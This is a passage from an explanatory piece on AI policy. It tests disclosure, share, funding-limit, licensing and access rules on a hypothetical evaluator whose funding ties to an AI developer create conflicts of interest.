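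Legislators have focused on who may evaluate. The common fund in Kalkar and colleagues' plan doesn't exist yet, and even in Illinois the developer commissions its own audit.

### How the rules would apply to one evaluator

Suppose a non-profit evaluator is about to assess a developer's new model. The evaluator's income is $20 million a year, including $5 million from a foundation that owns shares in the developer. One of the evaluator's researchers left the developer eight months ago and still owns $2 million of its shares. The developer also gives the evaluator free tokens worth $3 million a year.

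| Rule | Foundation with shares | Former employee | Free tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The evaluator publishes the gift and any shareholding it knows about | It publishes her old job and her shares | It publishes their value |
| AEF-1's rule on shares | No change | She stays off the assessment until she sells them | No change |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | The evaluator discloses the tie | She can't lead the audit, but might do a narrow technical job | They may count towards a limit on income from one company |
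| Common fund that assigns evaluators | The fund pays for this assessment, but the foundation still supports other work | The developer could cite her as a conflict and object to the evaluator | The fund could pay for the computing |
| Licensing | The licensing body decides whether the gift matters | It checks whether the evaluator followed its own rules | It decides whether they amount to financial dependence |
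| Legal right of access | No change | No change | The developer can't withhold the model, but could still end free use for other work |
| Second evaluator with other funders | The tie remains, but a very different second report might reveal bias | The same | The same |

The former employee's conflict of interest is the easiest problem to solve. She could sell her shares if the developer allowed it, but she might still be loyal to her old colleagues. The evaluator would do better to give her a different project and let her explain the developer's systems to the people doing the assessment.

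The tokens are worth about 13% of the evaluator's total support, including both cash and tokens. If the rule counted them, they would fall within a 15% limit but exceed a 10% one. Adan and colleagues treat grants as under an evaluator's control, because the donor can't take them back during the funded period, but they treat a provider's credits as only partly under its control. On that view, the tokens threaten the evaluator's independence more than the foundation's larger gift does. The evaluator could buy its own tokens for general research and accept free ones only for testing models that the developer hasn't released.

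The foundation is the hardest problem, because none of these rules would make the evaluator refuse its money. A government could add a rule that did, such as a limit on the share of an evaluator's income that may come from anyone with a large stake in the company it is assessing. With a limit of 10%, this evaluator could keep $2 million of the foundation's $5 million and would have to raise the other $3 million elsewhere. The foundation would also have to reveal what it owns, since an evaluator can't disclose a shareholding it doesn't know about. The limit should also cover stakes in the company's rivals, because a foundation that owns part of Anthropic could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI.
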